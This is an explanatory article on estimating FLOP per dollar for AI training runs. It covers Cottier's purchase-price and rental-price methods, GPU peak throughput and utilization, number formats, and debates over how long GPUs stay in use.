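# Estimating FLOP per dollar from GPU peak performance, purchase prices and rental prices

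## What FLOP per dollar means and how it turns compute into cost

FLOP per dollar (FLOP/$) is the number of floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of numerical computing) that one dollar buys. Forecasters use it to estimate the cost of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can often estimate how many operations it took and divide that number by FLOP/$ to get a cost in dollars.

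Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations in parallel. FLOP/$ therefore depends on how fast a GPU works and what the developer pays to use it. Developers can buy GPUs or rent them by the hour, and the method for estimating FLOP/$ differs between the two. Ben Cottier proposed both methods in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the computing behind AI.

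### Amounts of work and speeds

One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Operations that take more work count for more. A glossary on Netlib, a library of mathematical software, counts a division or a square root as four FLOP and a logarithm as eight. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and many chips perform one multiplication and one addition in a single instruction. Some measuring software counts that pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because GPU specifications usually do. An analyst who counted each pair once for the training run and twice for the chip would get about half the correct cost.

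FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed, while FLOP is an amount of computation, much like kilometres per hour and kilometres. The common abbreviation "FLOPs" can be read as either, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* argues against using it. In the discussion below the post, one participant quotes a remark about the language model GPT-3 in which "flops" apparently meant a speed in one place and an amount in another. Another participant points out that the fastest supercomputer of the time reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so a figure of 10²³ for GPT-3 could only be an amount.

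Another unit, the petaflop/s-day, measures an amount of computation, though its name resembles a speed. It equals the 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in a day.

### Training compute, with GPT-3 as the example

Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to train the final version of a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a good example because both usual ways to estimate training compute work for it.

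The first way is to count operations. During training the model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the machine first computes the model's prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two FLOP for every parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers in the network. It then works out how to change the parameters (the backward pass). That takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the machine has to compute two sets of gradients at each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs. The total is about six FLOP per parameter per token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3's size as 175 billion parameters and its training as 300 billion tokens:

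6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

The second way is to multiply the number of chips by the training time and by the speed that each chip achieved. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, listed 10,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs running for 14.8 days at 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s each:

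10,000 × 14.8 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Patterson and colleagues may have calculated either the number of chips or the number of days from the total FLOP. They list the speed and the total FLOP among the quantities that OpenAI measured, but not the number of chips or days.

### Why forecasters start from compute

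A forecaster who knows how many chips a developer used, for how long and at what price can calculate the cost without FLOP/$, but that information is hard to find. The GPT-3 paper lists parameters and training tokens in tables, but describes the hardware only as V100 GPUs on part of a Microsoft cluster. Patterson and colleagues published the chip count almost a year later.

Publications often left out the hardware or the training time, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which sometimes had to guess the GPU from the year of publication. Cottier looked for the hardware behind 124 systems whose training compute Epoch AI had already estimated, and found it in the publications for 78 of them.

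Dollar figures are even scarcer. Willison (2025) posted one, from a writer's account of hearing from Anthropic that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. This is useful for checking an estimate, but only to within a factor of several.

But many forecasts need costs in dollars rather than FLOP. Cottier wanted to know which organisations could afford to develop very powerful AI and how long spending could keep growing. He forecast, for example, when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US economic output in 2021. His best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

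Starting from compute has become less of an advantage as developers have become more secretive. Laboratories now usually withhold training compute for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This Chinese news report covers a rare disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That threshold is about 300 times GPT-3's training compute. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing the company needs to train Claude.

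At a given FLOP/$, an error in estimated compute causes a proportional error in estimated cost. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov lowered his guess of the compute Anthropic used to train its Opus 4 models from the equivalent of 50,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs to 25,000. That revision would halve the estimated cost of the compute.

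### From speed per dollar to work per dollar

A chip's price-performance is its peak FLOP/s divided by its purchase price. Based on the long-run trend for GPUs, Cottier estimated that each dollar spent on hardware in 2017 bought about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of peak performance.

How much computation that dollar buys depends on how long the owner uses the chip. At full speed, one hour yields 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per dollar, and two years of continuous use yield 6.3 × 10¹⁷. Because price-performance doesn't include this time, dividing training compute by it gives a result in dollar-seconds rather than dollars.

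Cottier supplied the missing period by assuming that a developer uses a GPU for two years before replacing it. He also assumed that training achieves 35% of peak speed, a fraction known as utilization:

10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar × 63 million seconds × 0.35 = 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

A rental price is quoted in dollars per hour, so using it requires no assumption about how long the chip will last.

### The cost identity

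With FLOP/$ in hand, the conversion is a single division:

training cost = training compute ÷ FLOP/$

It is easy to see where this comes from. Suppose a developer uses N chips for T seconds and pays p dollars for each chip for each second. The cost is N × T × p. The compute is N × T × peak throughput × utilization, where peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s in the chip's specification. Dividing the compute by the cost gives the number of operations per dollar, and both N and T cancel:

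FLOP/$ = peak throughput × utilization ÷ p

This cancellation makes the approach practical. Developers often leave out the number of chips and the training time, but forecasters don't need either if they can find the compute another way.

What remains is to find p, and here the two methods part. For a developer who owns the chips, p is the purchase price spread over the replacement time, which is the total time a chip is in use before the owner replaces it. For a developer who rents, p is simply the rental price. Written out in full:

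Purchase-price method: FLOP/$ = peak throughput × utilization × replacement time ÷ purchase price

Rental-price method: FLOP/$ = peak throughput × utilization ÷ rental price per unit of time

Replacement time has to be in seconds to match FLOP/s, and an hourly rental price has to be divided by 3,600.

The identity also explains how compute and cost can grow at different rates. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one advantage of compute as a measure for regulators is that it is proportionate to what a developer spends on computing. That holds at any one time, but FLOP/$ rises over the years, so the same run gets cheaper. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute grows by a factor of 4.4 a year from 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. If growth is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year, the growth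 rate of cost is the growth rate of compute minus that of FLOP/$. Cottier took compute growth of about 0.7 OOMs per year, subtracted 0.12 for the improvement in GPU price-performance, and got a rate close to the 0.51 he found by fitting a line to the cost estimates.

### Bounds turn over

A run's cost is its compute divided by FLOP/$, so an upper bound on FLOP/$ gives a lower bound on cost, and vice versa.

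An imaginary run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost at least $2.5 million if a dollar bought at most 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at most $10 million if a dollar bought at least 10¹⁷ FLOP.

That range leaves out any error in the compute. Cottier allowed for published compute estimates being off by a factor of two in either direction. The lower bound on cost would then combine the smallest plausible compute with the largest plausible FLOP/$, and the upper bound would combine the largest compute with the smallest FLOP/$. In the example, this widens the range to between $1.25 million and $20 million.

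### Where the methods come from, and a clash of names

Cottier recommended this pair of methods for future work near the end of his 2023 report, but did not use them to produce its results. He credits AI and computing researcher Lennart Heim with suggesting some of the ideas. The methods were meant to give bounds on training cost, where the report had only point estimates. Bounds would be useful because he thought, with 90% confidence, that the true cost of a given system might be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 times the better of his two estimates.

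Both formulas in the recommendations omit utilization, although the formula used for the report's main results includes it. Utilization belongs in both because no training run reaches peak speed.

Cottier calls the two proposals "FLOP/$ estimation method 1" and "FLOP/$ estimation method 2", which are easy to confuse with "Method 1" and "Method 2", the names he had already given to the procedures behind his results.

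| Cottier's label | Procedure | Place in the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | Takes price-performance from the trend line for all GPUs, at the date of the system's publication | Results for 124 systems |
| Method 2 | Takes the price-performance of the GPU that the developer actually used | Results for 48 systems |
| FLOP/$ estimation method 1 | The purchase-price method | Future work |
| FLOP/$ estimation method 2 | The rental-price method | Future work |

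Cottier's Method 1 and Method 2 are both versions of the purchase-price method, and both assume the same utilization and two years of use. Cottier based none of his own cost estimates on rental prices. Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute also has a "Method 1" and a "Method 2", but there they mean counting operations and calculating compute from GPU time. The names "purchase-price method" and "rental-price method" avoid this confusion.

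### What the cost covers

"Training cost" here means the cost of the compute for the final training run, which produced the finished model. It leaves out staff, failed runs and experiments. Cottier also excluded the costs of collecting and preparing data, maintaining hardware and software, fine-tuning for particular applications, and running the model once people use it.

The definition is this narrow mostly because researchers generally don't report the computing that went into anything but the final model, as Epoch AI explained when it compiled its data on training compute. Patterson and colleagues describe an automated machine learning project in which the exploratory work took about as much computing as the final training, so including it would roughly double the cost.

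A company's whole budget is also different from the cost of training one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A training-cost estimate for one Claude model should be far lower.

The phrase "final training run" has become less clear since GPT-3, whose 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP went into a single stage of learning to predict text. Developers now train their models further, particularly to improve their reasoning. This took little compute at first. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 used less than 10% of the compute that went into GPT-4o's initial training. But the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a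 year for the initial stage, and Epoch AI expected that it could soon make up most of the total. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP includes the later stages, as backslashN pointed out. An estimate based on parameters multiplied by first-stage tokens omits them, so the resulting cost will be too low by the later stages' share.

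## Peak throughput and the share of it that training achieves

The purchase-price and rental-price methods have the same numerator, peak throughput multiplied by utilization. Manufacturers publish several peak throughputs for the same GPU. For the A100, released in 2020, NVIDIA lists figures from 19.5 to 624 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) in the formats that AI developers use, a 32-fold range.

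### Why one GPU has several peaks

Much of the spread comes from the number format, the way a chip stores numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. On NVIDIA's B200, the peak doubles from BF16 to FP8 and again from FP8 to FP4. The step from BF16 to FP8 is larger on Rubin, a newer chip, for which NVIDIA's preliminary specification gives 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, 17,500 for training in FP8 and 35,000 for training in FP4.

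The peak also depends on whether the GPU uses tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had them since the V100. The A100 reaches 78 TFLOP/s in FP16 without them and 312 with them. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so the tensor-core figure is usually the right one for a large run. However, Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute suggests using the FP16 figure without tensor cores or assuming a lower utilization, because tensor cores often work well only if, for example, the matrix dimensions are multiples of eight.

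From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and NVIDIA's sparse ratings are double the dense ones to reflect this. Training normally uses dense matrices, and Epoch AI's guide treats the sparse ratings as relevant only to running a finished model. The usual count of six FLOP per parameter per token also includes every multiplication, so it should be compared with the dense rating.

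Sparse ratings are easy to copy by mistake. NVIDIA's table for the H100 gives 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, with an asterisk. In an early datasheet for the same chip, NVIDIA (2024) explained in a footnote that the starred figures are half as high without sparsity. The specification for NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX servers mixes sparse and dense ratings on one page. It gives a sparse rating of 36,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for a server with B200s and a dense rating of 32,000 for one with Rubin GPUs. On a dense basis, the Rubin server is almost 1.8 times as fast, even though its listed figure is lower.

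Finally, NVIDIA sells the same chip on different boards, with different limits on power and cooling. NVIDIA's V100 datasheet (2019) lists tensor-core peaks of 112, 125 and 130 TFLOP/s for three versions. The B200 reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16 in an HGX server, where it can draw 1,000 watts. Lockwood lists 2,500 TFLOP/s for the version in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, where it can draw 1,200 watts. Choosing the wrong board usually causes an error of 10% to 20%, much smaller than the factor of two from sparsity. For a large run, Epoch AI's guide recommends the version made for server clusters over the one that plugs into a standard PCIe slot.

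### Dense peaks for six GPUs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for the first four GPUs below, and *Delta-Matching* (2026), a paper on training in FP8, gives the H100 figure. NVIDIA's 36,000 TFLOP/s for the B200 is for eight GPUs with sparsity, so the dense peak per GPU is half of that divided by eight, or 2,250 TFLOP/s. The last column lists other dense peaks from NVIDIA's specifications.

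| GPU | Format | Dense peak (TFLOP/s) | Other dense peaks (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | FP32 | 8 | |
| P100 (PCIe) | FP16 | 19 | |
| V100 (SXM2) | FP16 | 125 | FP32: 15.7 |
| A100 (SXM4) | FP16 or BF16 | 312 | FP32: 19.5 |
| H100 (SXM) | BF16 | 989 | FP32: 67; FP8: 1,979 |
| B200 (HGX) | BF16 | 2,250 | FP32: 75; FP8: 4,500; FP4: 9,000 |

Part of the rise from 8 to 2,250 comes from the move to shorter number formats and tensor cores, so any growth rate fitted to these figures is harder to interpret.

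The choice of peak feeds straight into FLOP/$. Suppose a developer rents H100s for $3 an hour, a round number for illustration, and achieves 35% of the dense BF16 peak:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $3 = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs $2.4 million. Using the sparse BF16 figure of 1,979 would double the estimated FLOP/$ and halve the estimated cost to $1.2 million. Using the sparse FP8 figure of 3,958 would reduce the estimated cost to $0.6 million, but the developer would still pay $2.4 million.

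### Why training falls short of the peak

Developers usually report utilization as model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

utilization = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak throughput

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the usual six FLOP per parameter for each token, plus a term for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. The attention term grows with the length of the text.

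MFU counts only the operations the model requires. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, but this recomputation doesn't raise MFU. This makes MFU suitable for cost estimates, because training compute calculated from parameters and tokens also leaves out the recomputation.

GPUs spend much of a training run waiting. Memory may supply data more slowly than the chip can process it, and GPUs in a cluster have to exchange results. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts communication overhead at about 10–15% for one common way of splitting the work across 64 GPUs. Developers may also split a model's layers into successive stages on different GPUs. The GPUs running later stages are then idle at the start of each batch, and those running earlier stages are idle at the end. With four stages, this idle time is about 15–25%. Larger models need more splitting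 of both kinds, so utilization tends to fall as models grow.

Even a chip that was never idle might run below its listed peak. NVIDIA bases the A100's peak rates on the boost clock, a higher speed that a chip reaches only when power and temperature allow.

### Cottier's 35%

Cottier's 2023 report for Epoch AI used the highest peak listed for each GPU, which for NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs was the tensor-core figure. He wanted the cost estimates to reflect the best performance developers could have achieved, and noted that this choice lowers them.

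Cottier's utilization of 35% is the average of two recommendations in Epoch AI's guide, 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. His dataset contained both kinds, but language models seemed to be the minority, so he thought 35% might be a little low.

For any one system, Cottier gave a 90% interval of 10% to 60%, based on 11 figures in the guide. The lowest figure, 10%, was a subjective estimate for projects that make little effort to optimize. The next lowest was 20% for GPT-3, which achieved 24.6 TFLOP/s per GPU against the V100's FP16 peak of 125 TFLOP/s. He set the top of the range 25 percentage points above 35% because the bottom was 25 points below it, and checked the result against Google's language model LaMDA, which had reached 56.5%.

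If GPT-3's training achieved 20% utilization, assuming 35% understates its cost by more than 40%. An estimate by the cloud company Lambda came closer, despite two mistakes. Lambda doubled the V100's FP32 peak of 14 TFLOP/s to get 28 for FP16, overlooking the tensor cores, which give that version of the V100 a peak of 112. It also in effect assumed 100% utilization. But 28 is a quarter of 112, as Cottier pointed out, and close to the speed that OpenAI's run achieved. FLOP/$ depends only on the product of peak and utilization, so the two mistakes nearly cancelled.

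### Utilization in recent runs

Two published runs from 2026 achieved utilization well below 35%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for steady pretraining and 18% after allowing for restarts. Both figures are percentages of 2,250 TFLOP/s, the dense BF16 peak of the B300 Max-Q. The lower figure is better for estimating cost, because the GPUs still cost money while a run restarts.

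Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token: 23.4 billion out of 501.3 billion. Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This takes about 2.3 million chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) at 18% of the peak, but would take 1.2 million at 35%. An estimate that uses Cottier's default of 35% would therefore be about half the real cost.

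The other run, described in *EngGPT2* (2026), averaged about 21% utilization over 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, with peaks of 31%. In a later stage on only 64 GPUs, the average dropped to about 8%, partly because of extra data-dependent processing. *EngGPT2* gives these percentages without stating the number format, so they are better evidence of how much utilization varies within a project than of how much computation a dollar bought.

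Developers of the language model BLOOM achieved a higher figure in 2022, 150 TFLOP/s on A100s, or 48% of the 16-bit peak, according to Cottier and colleagues. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%. Beam's design may partly explain its lower figure, since sending tokens to different experts adds communication. Two low results are not enough to replace the 35% default, but they are a reason to take the lower half of Cottier's range seriously for recent models.

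### A percentage of which peak?

Researchers use different peaks to calculate utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the format in which the model trains. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always uses the BF16 peak. The two methods give the same utilization for a BF16 run but different results for an FP8 or FP4 run.

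*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Hu trained an eight-billion-parameter model in BF16 and in two FP4 formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The MXFP4 version processed 37,200 tokens per second on each GPU, which Hu reports as 86.3% of a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. A B200 with that BF16 rating has a dense FP4 peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s, according to Lockwood. The other percentages below follow from these peaks and Hu's measured speeds.

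| Training format | Tokens per second per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of the format's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 44% | 44% |
| NVFP4, with NVIDIA's software | 27,600 | 64% | 16% |
| MXFP4, with Hu's software | 37,200 | 86% | 22% |

Because the FP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak, the third column could in principle exceed 100%. Either percentage gives the right answer when multiplied by the matching peak: 86% of 2,500 and 22% of 10,000 are both about 2,200 TFLOP/s. Multiplying 86% by the FP4 peak would make the estimated cost a quarter of the correct value.

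The table also shows that training speed rises less than the peak does. MXFP4 quadrupled the peak but only doubled the speed. One reason is that converting numbers to four bits takes time. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, and the largest value in these formats is 6, so each block of 16 or 32 numbers needs a shared scale. Calculating the scales and rearranging the data can cancel out the gain from faster multiplication. The MXFP4 run also ended with a training loss (a measure of prediction error) 2.1% higher than the BF16 run's, so its operations were worth slightly less.

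Switching to FP8 also speeds up training by less than the increase in peak throughput. The H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, but *μnit Scaling* (2025) found that training models of one to 13 billion parameters on 64 H100s was only 25–33% faster in FP8. *LLMQ* (2025), which introduces training software for consumer GPUs, reports a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models. A gain of 25–33% cuts the cost of training by 20–25%, but an analyst who switched from the BF16 to the FP8 peak and kept utilization at 35% would estimate a cut of half. To match the measured gain of 25–33%, the analyst would have to lower utilization to about 22–23% of the FP8 peak.

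Many runs also mix formats. NVIDIA trained the 56-billion-parameter version of *Nemotron-H* (2025) mostly in FP8, but kept the first four and last four layers in BF16. For such cases, *LLMQ* calculates how long each operation would take at the peak for its format, and divides the total by the actual time. In its example with a seven-billion-parameter model, 39.2 billion operations per token are in FP8 and 3.9 billion are in BF16. On an H100, the peak for this mixture would be about 1,810 TFLOP/s, somewhat below the FP8 peak.

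When a developer doesn't disclose the number format used in training, analysts have to guess. Epoch AI's guide suggests FP32 for work before 2019 and a 16-bit format for later large models from companies. The format matters for Cottier's choice of the highest peak because the V100's tensor-core peak is eight times its FP32 peak, and a system trained in FP32 could not have reached the higher figure.

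Models from 2025 and 2026 can no longer be assumed to have been trained in a 16-bit format. *Delta-Matching* lists the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T as trained largely in FP8, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as trained largely in FP4. Between BF16 and FP8, however, wrongly assuming BF16 causes the smaller error. Given the speed gains above and 35% utilization in BF16, it would make the cost estimate 25–50% too high, while wrongly assuming FP8 at the same 35% would make the estimate 50% too low.

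### How errors in the numerator move the bounds

Leaving utilization out of the formula is the same as setting it to 100%, which overstates FLOP/$ and understates cost. If the true utilization is 35%, the estimated cost is 35% of the true cost. For a run like Beam's, the estimate is 18% of the true cost.

Such an estimate can still be a lower bound on cost, because no run can exceed the peak for its own format, but it isn't a safe upper bound. The formula in Cottier's recommendations omits utilization, although he expected the rental-price method to give an upper bound because on-demand prices include a large profit margin. At 35% utilization, the rental price would have to be almost three times what the developer paid per hour to make up for the omission.

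Cottier's utilization range alone makes the upper bound six times the lower one. In the example of H100s at $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost between $1.4 million (at 60% utilization) and $8.4 million (at 10%).

When the format is unknown, combining the FP8 peak with the 60% share would make the lower bound on cost needlessly weak. The 60% comes from evidence that predates large-scale FP8 training, and the measured speed gains imply that 60% of peak in BF16 corresponds to roughly 40% in FP8.

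Errors in the numerator affect both methods equally. Dividing one formula by the other makes this clear:

FLOP/$ by purchase price ÷ FLOP/$ by rental price = replacement time × rental price per unit of time ÷ purchase price

Peak throughput and utilization cancel, so the ratio of the two estimates depends only on prices and replacement time. An analyst can therefore compare the two methods without knowing how efficiently anyone trains, but agreement between them is no evidence that the numerator is right. Using a sparse rating in both methods would halve both cost estimates without changing their ratio, while using it in only one would create a twofold gap unrelated to the difference between buying and renting.

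## The purchase-price method: spreading the price of a GPU over its replacement time

A developer who buys a GPU pays for it once, then uses it for years and for many purposes. The purchase-price method amortizes the price, which means assigning each training run a share in proportion to how long the run used the GPU.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier's 2023 report for Epoch AI starts from this formula:

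hardware cost = (training time ÷ replacement time) × number of chips × unit price

If a developer gets 24 months of use out of its GPUs and one run takes a month, the run's share is 1/24 of what the GPUs cost.

Dividing the run's compute by this cost gives the purchase-price formula again:

FLOP/$ = peak throughput × utilization × replacement time ÷ unit price

For GPT-3, Cottier used a V100 price of $9,029.66, adjusted for inflation, and a replacement time of two years, or 17,520 hours:

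$9,029.66 ÷ 17,520 hours = $0.52 per hour

The version of the V100 that plugs into a PCIe slot has a peak of 112 TFLOP/s. At 35% utilization, a dollar then buys:

112 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 63.1 million seconds ÷ $9,029.66 = 2.74 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

Dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by this number of FLOP per dollar gives $1.1 million, which is Cottier's estimate. The 125 TFLOP/s version of the chip would give $1.0 million at the same price. At the 24.6 TFLOP/s that Patterson and colleagues reported, the run takes about 3.55 million chip-hours and costs $1.8 million at $0.52 an hour.

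The replacement time and the unit price are the two inputs that belong to this method alone, and both are hard to pin down.

### The two-year assumption

Cottier's two-year replacement time matches an assumption in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation it might need with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain.

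Cottier's 90% interval for replacement time was one to four years of continuous use. He thought replacing GPUs in under a year would be unreasonable, because NVIDIA released new data-centre GPUs only about every two years and swapping hardware has its own costs. He based the upper limit on how soon AI developers had adopted better GPUs in the past. Cost is inversely proportional to replacement time, so this interval alone puts the cost of GPT-3 between $0.57 million and $2.3 million.

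The words "continuous use" matter. Replacement time counts only hours of use, which are fewer than the hours between purchase and disposal if the chip ever sits idle:

hours of use = calendar years × 8,760 × share of time in use

Suppose an owner replaces a V100 after two calendar years, during which it was idle 30% of the time. It worked for 12,264 hours, and each of those hours cost $0.74, rather than the $0.52 it would have cost with no idle time. Idle time is separate from utilization, which describes how fast a chip works during a run. An analyst who subtracts idle hours and also lowers utilization to account for them would count them twice.

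### How long GPUs last

GPUs rarely wear out within four years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gathers some of the evidence. On Delta, an American academic supercomputer, operators replaced only 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from the training of Meta's Llama 3, in which faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. But an interruption to the job doesn't always mean that a GPU needs replacing, since most memory errors clear up after a restart.

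Cottier and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from a less favourable case. The BLOOM training run had one or two failures a week on 384 A100s. At two failures a week, the average GPU would have lasted 3.7 years even if every failure had destroyed a GPU. NVIDIA's warranty also covers defects and component failures.

Cloud companies keep GPUs for much longer than four years. By Zeoli's count, they retired the K80 after about seven years, the V100 after eight and the P100 after nine, and never because the chips had stopped working. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. If the 80% is a share of time, the chips averaged at least 4.4 years of continuous work, more than the top of Cottier's range.

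However, old chips mostly do different work from new ones. Epoch AI measures a chip's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. After that, an owner can still use the chip for smaller models or for inference (running finished models). Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilization. They argue that using more chips can make up for older technology in inference.

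The purchase-price method also counts those later hours. It assigns the same share of the price to an hour of inference in a chip's seventh year as to an hour of frontier training in its first year, even though the hour of training is worth far more.

### Useful lives in company accounts

Large cloud companies have to publish how long they expect to use their servers. This period, called the useful life, resembles replacement time. The companies spread a server's cost over its useful life and report a share each year as depreciation. Useful lives of three or four years were once common, and five or six are now usual, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

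Amazon's filings, collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, show that it lengthened the assumed useful life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. In 2025 it cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. The 2024 change reduced that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion, and the 2025 change increased depreciation by $1.4 billion.

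Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years just as Amazon was shortening its own, and expected this to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Meta has since extended this to seven years for some servers that don't do AI work, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Among companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025).

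The table below shows what these periods would mean for GPT-3 if Cottier's other assumptions stayed the same and the GPUs were never idle.

| Replacement time | Who uses it | V100 cost per hour | Cost of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Cottier (low end) | $1.03 | $2.3 million |
| 2 years | Cottier (main assumption) | $0.52 | $1.1 million |
| 4 years | Cottier (high end), Nebius | $0.26 | $0.57 million |
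| 5 years | Lambda, Amazon for some servers | $0.21 | $0.46 million |
| 6 years | CoreWeave, Amazon for other servers | $0.17 | $0.38 million |

The lower rows need a correction because companies count useful lives in calendar years rather than years of use. The longest accounting life in the table is six years. A server that is busy two-thirds of that time provides four years of use, which is the top of Cottier's range.

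### Are the accounting lives too long?

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that companies depreciate their GPUs over too many years. In his view, NVIDIA releases new chips so quickly that a GPU's real economic life is closer to two or three years. He estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. NVIDIA disputed his criticisms in a memo to Wall Street analysts (Usvyatsky, 2025).

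Two essays from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) support Burry's position. One of them, *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argues that heat and electrical stress wear GPUs out early, and that chips become obsolete even sooner, since NVIDIA's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100. The low replacement rates on Delta are evidence against early wear, but not against early obsolescence.

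Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* counts an old chip as obsolete once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. A critic whose work Fortune (2026) describes sets a stricter test, under which the chip's revenue must also cover its purchase price and the cost of capital. The stricter test shows whether the purchase was a good investment, but the first test determines replacement time, because an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep using it for as long as it passes that test.

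Cooper defends the companies on the grounds that useful life is an estimate of how long a particular company will use its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different periods for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its servers early should also subtract the expected resale value before it spreads the cost. The purchase-price method has no term for resale. A GPU that sells for half its purchase price after two years has cost its owner 25% of the purchase price per year, compared with 50% under Cottier's assumption.

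A company can also incur charges if it overestimates the useful life of its equipment. Cooper gives the example of Amazon, which recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

Usvyatsky objects that companies chose the longer lives for their servers as a whole, when many data centres contained mostly ordinary processors rather than GPUs. This is the most important objection for anyone who wants to use these figures, because it makes a six-year life weak evidence about GPUs. Usvyatsky expects companies that use six years for GPUs to shorten it, as Amazon did.

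### What the rental of old A100s shows

Customers still rent A100s from cloud companies more than six years after NVIDIA released the chip in May 2020, so GPUs don't become worthless after two or three years. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) argues that rents for older chips in November 2026 count against Burry's claim. *AI Chip Lifespans* draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It argues that if demand for old chips were strong, rents would be high enough to justify what the owners paid, and that the available prices suggest they aren't.

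Both can be partly right, because a chip can be worth running long after it has stopped earning back its purchase price. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) similarly argues that good rents for old chips are evidence that the chips are still useful, but don't prove that a company has spread their cost correctly. Rents also rise in shortages and fall in gluts, so one year's prices can mislead in either direction.

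A particular chip can also be newer than its design. Customers kept buying A100s for years after 2020, so an A100 rented in 2026 may be only three or four years old. The retirement dates for the K80, P100 and V100 have the same weakness.

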